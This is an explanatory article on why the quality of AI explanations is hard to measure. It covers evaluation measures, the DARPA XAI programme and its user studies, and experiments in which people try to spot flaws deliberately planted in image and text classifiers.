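# Why explanation quality is hard to measure: choosing test problems and metrics for explainable AI

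## What an explanation of an AI decision is and what can be measured about it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that studies how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. It is needed because most current systems run on a very large number of numerical settings instead of rules written by people. Training adjusts these settings until the outputs fit past data, and the final values mean almost nothing to a person reading them.

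In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system, such as one that sorts mail by postal code, can do without explanations when its errors do little harm or when long use has shown that it works. Explanations become useful, they argue, when people cannot fully specify what they want. For example, a bank may want its lending model to be fair but be unable to write a test for every form of unfairness. Someone who can see the reasons for a refusal may notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

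An explanation is information a person receives about why an AI system produced an output, or about how the system generally behaves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind local and the second global. An explanation method is the procedure that produces explanations.

### Five explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan to a woman who earns €2,400 a month, owes €9,000 on credit cards and started her job seven months ago. The bank could explain the refusal in several ways.

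A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, for example minus 40 points for the debt, minus 25 for the short time in the job, and plus 10 for the income. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods of this type. For an image or a text, the scores usually appear as colours laid over the input, forming a heat map, also called a saliency map. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular family of methods, and the 24 respondents who had used it chose from 16 different techniques.

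The bank could instead show her similar examples, meaning past borrowers with records like hers who failed to repay. Or it could offer a counterfactual, a change to the application that would have reversed the outcome. For example, she would have got the loan if her debts had been below €7,200. The bank could also give a rule that covers other applicants too, such as that the model recommends refusal for anyone who owes more than three months' income and has spent less than a year in the job.

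Finally, the bank could explain its decision in a paragraph of ordinary prose. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but it can be the hardest to verify. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a set-up in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. Its output tends to sound right, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that the output matches what the model did.

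### What there is to measure

The first measure, faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. If the attribution identifies the debt as the main cause of the decision, but deleting the debt from the application leaves the model's output unchanged, the attribution is probably unfaithful. Researchers can run checks like this by computer, without human subjects.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, separate the two with a thought experiment. They start with an explanation that is both faithful and convincing, then keep its wording and replace the model with one that works differently. Readers will find the explanation as convincing as before, though it is now false. Readers may also reject a faithful explanation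 because it seems implausible. For example, they may dismiss an explanation that attributes a decision to the applicant's postcode, even though the model does use the postcode and the bank would benefit greatly from knowing that. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their questionnaire for measuring it has items on whether the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and helps the user judge when to trust the system. To test the questionnaire, they had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was only marginally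 significant because there were so few raters. The test was also fairly easy, since the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. It provides some evidence that the scale separates decent explanations from very poor ones, but no evidence that satisfied users have understood anything. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which users' ratings fell after the users took a test of what they had understood.

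A mental model test measures how well a person understands how a system works and when it fails. In a common version, called forward simulation, the subject sees a new case, for example a loan application, perhaps with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. A prediction that matches the output scores a point even when the model is wrong about the borrower.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) defines task performance as whether the system, possibly including its user, works better or more efficiently with the explanation than without it. The natural comparison group is an advice-only condition, in which people see the AI's output but no explanation.

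Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Measuring it takes two numbers, one for each behavior, because a person who always agrees with the AI would follow all of its correct answers but overrule none of its wrong ones.

Hoffman and colleagues link most of these measures in a chain, which the US defence research agency DARPA used as the framework for a research programme. They hypothesise that good explanations satisfy users, that satisfied users form better mental models, and that better mental models lead to appropriate trust and better performance. If this held reliably, a short questionnaire about satisfaction could replace the measures later in the chain.

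We can easily construct a case where it fails, using invented numbers. Suppose three groups of loan officers each judge the same 100 past applications, whose outcomes the bank knows. The model's recommendation is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. One group sees only the recommendation, the second sees it with a terse table of feature attributions, and the third sees it with fluent written reasons.

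| What the officers see | Satisfaction (out of 7) | Followed the model when it was right (of 80) | Overruled it when it was wrong (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | not asked | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| With attribution table | 3.8 | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| With written reasons | 6.2 | 78 | 3 | 81 |

The officers love the written reasons, but after reading them they give up nearly every objection, including the sound ones. They catch 3 of the model's 20 mistakes, compared with 10 when they see no explanation. Total accuracy barely drops, because they also stop overruling good recommendations. Real experiments have found similar splits between preference and performance. Schuff and colleagues cite one in which people preferred the decision aid they performed worse with.

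### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is, and most later writers have kept their scheme.

The least demanding level, which they call functionally grounded, uses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule or the number of features an attribution mentions. It requires computing time but no human subjects or ethics approval. It doesn't show that the property helps anyone, which is why Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly after human experiments have validated the kind of model or property in question. However, leaving people out may be better for measuring faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that human judges tend to prefer simple explanations close to their own expectations, and so mark down methods that faithfully expose a model's odd behaviour.

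Human-grounded evaluation gives a simplified task to lay people, often crowd workers hired per task through an online platform. Subjects may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what change to an input would flip that output. Researchers must pay the subjects and get ethical approval, but they can recruit far more people than a bank has loan officers, and they can control the difficulty of the task. The results may not carry over to the loan officers, however. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, object that hardly anyone's job is to predict a model's output. They doubt that skill at this is either necessary or sufficient for good decisions.

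In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or part of it. This gives the most direct evidence available, but it is also the most expensive method because experts' time costs a great deal, and the results may apply only to that task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations would help the same experts.

Even when a study measures how well people do a task, it may not show whether explanations helped them. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists tried to predict dangerous drops in blood oxygen from records of past operations. The doctors did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. No group saw the model's prediction without the explanations, so the prediction alone may account for the improvement.

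### Why every result depends on the set-up

A bank can check the accuracy of a lending model by waiting and counting the bad loans, but there is no equivalent check for explanations. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) contrasts the well-defined metrics for prediction with the lack of agreed criteria for explainability. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) adds that the literature contains no threshold for acceptable quality, so a study can at most show that one explanation beats another on some criterion. In the survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 4 had evaluated theirs with a user study.

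Measuring explanation quality therefore requires choosing a task, a set of subjects, a comparison and a measure, and each choice can change the result. In the invented loan experiment, for example, changing the measure from satisfaction to correct decisions moves the written reasons from first place to last.

If officers with no AI get 70 cases right, a study comparing them with officers given written reasons would report a gain of 11 cases, even though the recommendation alone produces a gain of 12. If the participants were students who know nothing about lending, the second half of appropriate reliance, rejecting wrong recommendations, may drop sharply in every group, because the students have no grounds for overruling anything.

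The choice of model matters just as much, though this is less obvious. If the three groups behave exactly as they do in the table, so that officers with written reasons still follow 97.5% of right recommendations and overrule 15% of wrong ones, but the model is right 95 times in 100, then written reasons give about 93 correct decisions, the bare recommendation 88 and the attribution table about 87. The order has reversed, even though the officers' habits and the explanations are the same, because deferring to the model leads to more correct decisions when the model is seldom wrong. A researcher who tested only one of the two models would have found a clear result, but the other model would have given the opposite one.

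### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a research librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested testing on people. The researchers checked those by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30 or 40%.

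The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one from a short list that included "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "feedback", but not "study". It therefore missed papers whose abstracts mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases, as well as papers that described their experiments only in the main text. Rong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, included "user study" among their search terms and found 97 papers with human subjects in five years of selected conferences. Suh and colleagues allow that their criteria could be off by a factor of ten, which would still put the share at only 7%.

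Counts based on the papers themselves are higher. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. In a third of them, the only evidence was hand-picked examples, and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of those user studies, or about one in twenty of all the papers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11% included user studies and 56% tested faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, because the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The fall in the share of papers with user studies, from 22% to 11%, may reflect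 the different selection of papers rather than a trend.

*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews research on recommendation systems. It distinguishes testing whether a system matches its designers' specifications from testing whether it works as intended in the real world, and finds that researchers strongly favour testing against specifications. Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, reports that 88% of the papers used case studies, 19% used surveys and 4% used operational evaluations, which test the system in use.

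Together, the counts suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of papers proposing explanation methods test them on people, and perhaps one in twenty on the intended users. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some used two or three experts, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. In many papers, participants only said whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

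## The DARPA programme: easy test problems, crowd workers and students

DARPA, the US defence research agency, meant its explainable AI programme for intelligence analysts who sift through an algorithm's recommendations and operators who send autonomous vehicles on missions. From May 2017 it funded eleven research teams to build AI systems that explain themselves, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. In the first year, most of these teams tested their explanations on crowd workers and students.

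David Gunning, who managed the programme until 2019, had met some of the analysts early on. In a January 2019 interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, he recalled one who had to put her name on every recommendation she passed along and would get the blame if the algorithm had made a mistake.

### The plan of 2016

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) was a call for proposals in two problem areas. In data analysis, an AI system would pick out events of interest from video, images and other records, and a person would decide which of its finds to pursue and which were false alarms. In autonomy, a system would learn to control a simulated vehicle, and a person would decide how and when to use it on later missions. This system would learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually shifting towards those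 that earn more points.

DARPA wanted test problems where an explanation would be useful. For video, it asked for problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone. For autonomy, it wanted explanations of the high-level decisions an operator cares about and had little interest in low-level motor control.

Teams would work on their own test problems for the first 18 months, then all work on common problems set by a government evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, for the remaining 30. DARPA asked bidders to choose their own problems with the common ones in mind and to avoid a "unique, tailored problem" for each project. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) even suggested problems that might grow into an open international competition.

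Shared test problems would have let DARPA compare the teams' methods. If one team raises people's scores by ten points in a driving simulator, and another by five on questions about photographs, nobody can tell which team has the better explanations. The two gains could be compared if both teams used the same simulator, subjects and test. By November 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) had listed candidate problems: answering questions about images and films, recognising activities in video, playing strategy games such as StarCraft II, and controlling vehicles.

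From the start, DARPA expected developers to run automated checks as often as they liked, to use crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk perhaps once a month, and to test people on more complex tasks once a year. Gunning told bidders that "surrogate users" would try out the trained systems, so the people in the tests did not have to be analysts or operators.

### Four conditions and a chain of measures

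The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list four planned conditions. In three of them, people would use the new system without explanations, with full explanations, or with partial explanations from which the team had removed something. In the fourth, a control, they would use a state-of-the-art conventional system that could not produce explanations.

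An invented example shows why all four are useful. Suppose analysts must judge 100 items that an AI system has flagged as suspicious.

| Condition | Correct when the system works alone | Correct when an analyst decides with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional system | 90 | 91 |
| New system, no explanation | 84 | 85 |
| New system, partial explanation | 84 | 88 |
| New system, full explanation | 84 | 89 |

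With the same model underneath, the explanations raise the analysts' score from 85 to 89. The partial version keeps most of that gain, so the team could probably simplify the display. But the analysts would still do better with the conventional system, because making the new one explainable reduced its correct answers by six. A study with only the two middle rows and the last one would look like a success because it would leave out this comparison.

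DARPA assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. By the end of the programme, its managers were more hopeful. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters*, reports evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, though perhaps not in every case.

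Gunning told TechTalks that teams would first show people the system without explanations, then show it with explanations, either to the same people or to a different group. Using the same people removes differences between individuals, but it introduces a practice effect. Someone who has already watched a system make fifty decisions will probably predict the next fifty better, even if the explanations are useless.

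The teams were to measure the accuracy of the AI model and the effectiveness of its explanations in every condition. Gunning and Aha list five categories of effectiveness: explanation goodness, user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance. To measure explanation goodness, an assessor compares the explanation with criteria fixed in advance, so no user is needed. DARPA's original framework also offered "extra credit" if users could find and correct the system's errors, which DARPA thought most machine learning systems at the time could not support.

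The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, arranged these measures along Hoffman and colleagues' chain from explanation to performance. In their diagram, a user may begin with unearned trust or mistrust. Explanations revise the user's mental model, and appropriate trust replaces the initial attitude. Each stage has its own test, so a researcher can in principle find the stage at which an explanation fails. If users understand the system better but perform no better, they may have learned something that the task did not require.

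DARPA wanted a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be, and the psychology team was to check the predictions against the other teams' results. A working model would have let developers discard weak explanations before recruiting participants. But Gunning and colleagues admit that it "proved to be a bridge too far", and the team delivered descriptive models instead.

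### Problems that anyone could learn

Gunning told TechTalks that most teams in the first year were using "Mechanical Turkers or college sophomores". They had designed most of their problems so that people needed little domain knowledge and were easy to train. One team's system searched for lost hikers in a simulated national park. Berkeley's team had a driving simulator in which the AI explained its turns. Gunning and Aha list other first-phase problems, including answering questions about pictures, detecting pedestrians, playing the Atari game Amidar and recognising activities in cooking videos.

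The teams had 18 months to build a new kind of model, an interface and an experiment, and they expected to revise all three. They could recruit students or crowd workers again after each revision, but analysts are scarce and much of what they look at is secret. Gunning hoped that later phases would use unclassified overhead video and real military personnel. Even studies with students needed ethical review by both a local board and the Department of Defense.

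However, an explanation may add nothing if the test problem is one that everyone understands. Suppose an AI system reports that there are three trucks in a photograph. A person can check this by counting the trucks. The heat map over the photograph might be perfectly faithful, but it won't improve the person's answer, because the person never needed the AI. An analyst with a thousand hours of video to review is much more likely to need it.

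Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving the correct one. Being able to count trucks doesn't tell people when the system will miscount them, so an explanation might help. Researchers working in easy domains are therefore more likely to use this task, called forward simulation, even though it is further from what the analyst does. The Rutgers team, which explained a model by showing well-chosen examples from its training data, tested both familiar images and unfamiliar ones, where people couldn't rely on knowing the answer. Gunning and Aha report that the examples made people's reasoning about the model more accurate.

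A test problem can also be too hard. If the AI behaves so strangely that people can only guess what it will do, even with explanations, the experiment cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. In a problem of useful difficulty, people must be able to learn the rules within minutes, the AI must do things they would not expect from the rules alone, and the explanations must contain information that also applies to the next case. Gunning listed choosing good test problems among the programme's difficulties and told TechTalks that it is "not as obvious as you think it might be."

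### A tank, four targets and 124 participants

Oregon State University's team built a game for the purpose. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes a DARPA-funded experiment that the team ran in September and October 2018.

In the game, an AI agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. It must attack an object in one of them. The object may be a fort, a town, a city or another tank, and may belong to a friend or an enemy. The agent gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its friends do. A large enemy fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank. After destroying its target, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when the tank is destroyed.

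The researchers kept the game this small on purpose. StarCraft II, a strategy game, offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at a time, and people who watch such games often miss the events that researchers want to ask about. In the smaller game, everyone saw the same 14 decisions, with four options each.

For each target, the agent estimates Q, the total number of points it can expect from then on if it attacks that target, with later points counting for less. It then picks the target with the highest Q. The researchers trained it to estimate six types of reward separately, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The total is the sum of the parts:

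Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation on the map and a is the target. The first type of explanation, reward bars, draws each part as a bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects +140 from enemy forts and −60 from harm to friends if it attacks a large fort, and +80 and −10 if it attacks a small one. The totals are 80 and 70, so it attacks the large fort. The bars show more than the slight preference visible in the totals, because they reveal that the agent expects this attack to harm its friends more, but that the extra points from enemy forts outweigh the harm.

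The other explanation was a set of heat maps of the game board. To produce them, the researchers changed one property of one object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30%, and recalculated a part of Q. The more that value changed, the brighter the object appeared. There were separate maps for health, size, friend or enemy, city or fort, and the presence of a tank.

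The 124 participants came from the university. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI, but just over half were studying engineering, and 97 had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games. Each participant received $20 for a two-hour session, according to a shorter account of the study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019).

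One group saw no explanation, one saw heat maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. These groups cover three of the programme's four conditions, because heat maps alone and reward bars alone both count as partial explanations. The experiment had no conventional agent for comparison, so it could not show whether splitting up the rewards made the agent play better or worse.

After a 20-minute tutorial with three practice decisions, participants worked through the 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the target they expected the tank to attack, and wrote down why. They saw the agent's choice and, except in the first group, its explanation only after they had answered. Each prediction therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations.

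At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions against four ideas, each worth 25 points: that the agent follows a consistent policy, that it maximises its score, that it prefers attacking enemies to attacking friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and deducted a few for some errors.

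### Better descriptions, no clear gain in prediction

People who saw both explanations wrote better descriptions than people who saw none (p = 0.005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points, which is large, although scores within each group also varied widely. People who saw only one explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw none. When the researchers pooled the groups, the benefit of reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), but the benefit of heat maps was not (p = 0.086).

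The reward bars also helped a few people notice a flaw in the agent. During training, the agent sometimes moved at random, which could mean attacking its own side, and the penalties for this affected its estimates. The random moves stopped after training, but the agent still predicted heavy losses from harming friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Eight participants noticed this overestimate, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is encouraging for the use of explanations to expose faults, though more than fifty others saw the bars and did not mention the flaw.

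The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved as the session went on. Each group, including the one without explanations, predicted several decisions more accurately than the others did. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the reward bars helped people predict the agent.

| Decisions | How well people predicted the agent |
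|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% were right without any explanation |
| 4, 7, 10 and 12 | Every group did no better than guessing (25%) |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with no explanation did best, and people with both did worst |
| 1, 8 and 14 | The researchers describe no particular pattern |

Four of the 14 decisions were too easy to leave much room for improvement. At decision 5, for example, there was only one enemy on the map, and almost everyone saw that the tank would attack it. Four others were so counter-intuitive that no group beat chance. The researchers had designed the game themselves and had complete control over the maps, the agent and the interface, so these results support Gunning's remark about test problems.

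At decisions 4 and 7, both very hard to predict, the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening its friends and attacked another enemy instead. It ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. People who had seen reward bars predicted these two choices more often than other participants did, though still rarely. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden that advantage, along with the harm at decisions 6, 9 and 11.

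Decision 6 shows how someone can understand an agent better but predict its action less accurately. One participant, who had seen both explanations, reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health and predicted the wrong target. Another, who had seen no explanation, correctly predicted that it would attack the enemy with the least health. The scoring guide counts a preference for healthy targets as a correct description of the agent. That rule holds in general but failed in this case, so the two measures of a mental model, describing the agent and predicting its actions, could rank these two participants in opposite orders.

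The full explanation may also have been more than people could take in. The group with both explanations saw 24 bars, one for each combination of four targets and six types of reward, and four rows of heat maps, while the heat-map group saw only one row. The combined group's extra time per decision was more than the extra time for bars and the extra time for heat maps added together. Anderson and colleagues report that 17 of the 27 times someone ran out of time were in this group. The design is also flawed, because the combined group saw more heat maps as well as a second type of explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of combining explanations from the effect of showing more.

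The choice of students probably mattered too. Without reward bars, people with a background in gaming or engineering tended to write better descriptions than the others, but this advantage largely disappeared among people who had the bars. Perhaps the bars showed people what gamers could already work out, in which case a sample with fewer gamers might have shown a larger benefit. The groups are too small to settle this, but the possibility is a reason to distrust any single figure for how much the bars help "non-experts".

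Participants did not face the operator's problem of choosing between this agent and another, or deciding which missions to give it. Their scores measure two aspects of a mental model and give little information about task performance or appropriate reliance. The experiment did not test whether participants who spotted the agent's exaggerated fear would make better decisions about where to use it.

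### What became of the common problems

In January 2019, Gunning still expected the test problems to merge into four or five common ones, as he told TechTalks. Instead, the teams kept their separate problems, and the programme held three major evaluations, one in its first phase and two in its second. Gunning and colleagues write that it had quickly become clear that exploring a variety of approaches across many domains would be more valuable.

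The evaluators instead set a common standard for the quality of the experiments. A group at the Naval Research Laboratory under Eric Vorm developed an "explanation scoring system" that rated the design of each user study, including the task, the domain, the explanations and their interface, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A team could lose marks, for example, for choosing unsuitable subjects or an analysis that did not fit its hypothesis.

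A score of this sort rates the experiment rather than the explanation, so a careful experiment showing that an explanation is useless should score highly. DARPA could use the scores to decide which results to believe, but not to judge whether Oregon State's reward bars were better than Berkeley's explanations of a car's turns, because the two teams had used different tasks and AI systems. The programme set out to give future developers a portfolio of methods to choose from, but without common test problems they had little evidence for choosing among them.

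There were still good reasons for the change. Reward bars require an agent that learns from several types of reward, so they make no sense for a system that answers questions about photographs. Any common problem would have excluded some methods and favoured others, and with eleven teams the results might have reflected how well each method suited the problem. Teams that compete on a fixed test also tend to tune their systems to it, and DARPA had written in 2016 that the common problems should vary to prevent such over-engineering. Separate problems let each team look for a setting where its kind of explanation might matter, and let the programme explore many more such settings. DARPA could have compromised by adding one small shared problem in each area to the teams' own, which would have preserved at least some comparisons.

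Human testing was rare in the field, but the programme did a great deal of it. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, took part unsupervised, many of them on Mechanical Turk, so no researcher could see whether they were paying attention. Supervising everyone would have been slow. Oregon State needed 55 sessions for its 124 participants, and at that rate the whole programme would have needed about 5,600 sessions.

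These totals group participants by how closely researchers supervised them and don't record their expertise. The supervised participants could include students, and the totals don't show how many of the 12,700 people were analysts or operators. Gunning and colleagues call user studies the gold standard for assessing explanations and report that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in experimental psychology or human-computer interaction. They also write that different types of user need different explanations, and that the field still lacked well-established measures of effectiveness that developers could easily use.

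## Huskies and wolves: can people spot a planted flaw?

In 2016, the year before DARPA's teams started work, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin at the University of Washington tried a test with a much clearer right answer than the tank game. They built a bad image classifier on purpose and checked whether explanations would help people notice what was wrong with it. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, used the test to support LIME, the explanation method it introduced.

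The researchers trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" if there wasn't, whatever the animal looked like.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were right except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow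 or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. If the probability of "wolf" drops whenever a certain patch is grey, that patch probably matters. To score the patches, LIME fits a simple formula, g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, in which zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. It chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of π(f − g)² over all the copies, where f is the classifier's output and π is larger for copies that resemble the original. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight, which keeps the result readable. The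 students saw the highest-scoring patches with the rest of the picture greyed out, so for the misclassified husky they saw mostly snow.

The jump from 12 to 25 is unlikely to be due to chance. But a practice effect is possible, since no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and almost half of the students had already thought of the snow on the first look.

### Choosing and repairing text classifiers

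Ribeiro and colleagues also tested lay people recruited on Mechanical Turk, this time using a flaw that occurred naturally in the data. A well-known collection of posts from online discussion groups includes groups about Christianity and atheism, and a classifier can separate the two by clues unrelated to religion. For example, the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are from the atheism group.

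A classifier trained on these posts got 94.0% right on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second classifier, which scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Someone choosing between the two by their scores on held-out posts would therefore pick the one that does worse on the web pages.

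The workers saw six documents, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and document selection method had 100 workers. They were good at picking the better classifier with every combination, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. However, everyone saw explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

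In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each made a new version, five more people revised each version, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, though the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning.

This is probably the most practical result in the paper, because the workers improved the classifier. But they judged the words by meaning, so they might have chosen to delete "Posting" and "Host" just as well if they had seen only a plain list of the most common words in the posts. Testing another group with such a list would have shown how much LIME contributed.

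### Why researchers plant flaws

When researchers plant a flaw in an image classifier, they know which features matter and can mark a subject's account of them right or wrong. They can't do this with an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows for certain which features matter.

The test also doesn't require hard-to-find experts, since anyone can recognise snow. And unlike in truck counting, an explanation can tell people something new, because people who can tell a husky from a wolf still don't know how the classifier does it.

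Spotting such flaws would also be very useful in practice. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model can score well in one hospital and fail in the next. Someone who spots the false cue beforehand can stop the hospital from using the model.

### When nobody mentions the background

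Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants looked at photographs of dogs, the model's breed predictions, and heat maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

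One of the models had a planted flaw much like the snow. In its training images, each of the ten breeds always appeared against its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The participants also rated a sound model and several with other defects, including one trained on random labels. The study used three kinds of heat map, all based on how a model's output responds to changes in the pixels.

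| Heat map | Mean rating, sound model | Mean rating, model that used backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The researchers conclude that people did not convincingly reject the flawed model. People did reject the models with other defects, but mainly because the breed labels were wrong. The conclusion seems a little harsh for Gradient and SmoothGrad, where the ratings fell by more than a point and a half. But with Integrated Gradients, people rated the flawed model slightly higher than the sound one. Since everybody saw heat maps, the study did not measure how people would have judged the predictions alone.

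The follow-up fixed this. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned a randomly chosen half of the participants about possible false cues. Some participants saw only predictions. Others saw either SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has named, such as "stripes".

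The paper's planted cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The researchers checked that each flaw had taken hold by adding the cue to images without it. They called a model flawed if this changed its answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and sound if every cue they tested did so less than 10% of the time. Participants again rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. These are the median ratings:

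| What people saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: sound model | Warned: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who weren't warned never clearly rejected the flawed model, and among those who were, only the TCAV group did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already suspect the cue.

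The medians allow a milder reading. Without any warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made the people who saw them hesitate. But a rating of 3 is only neutral, and a company might well sell a model that its testers rated neutral. In the TCAV group, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, which put the flawed model below the middle of the scale but didn't widen the gap.

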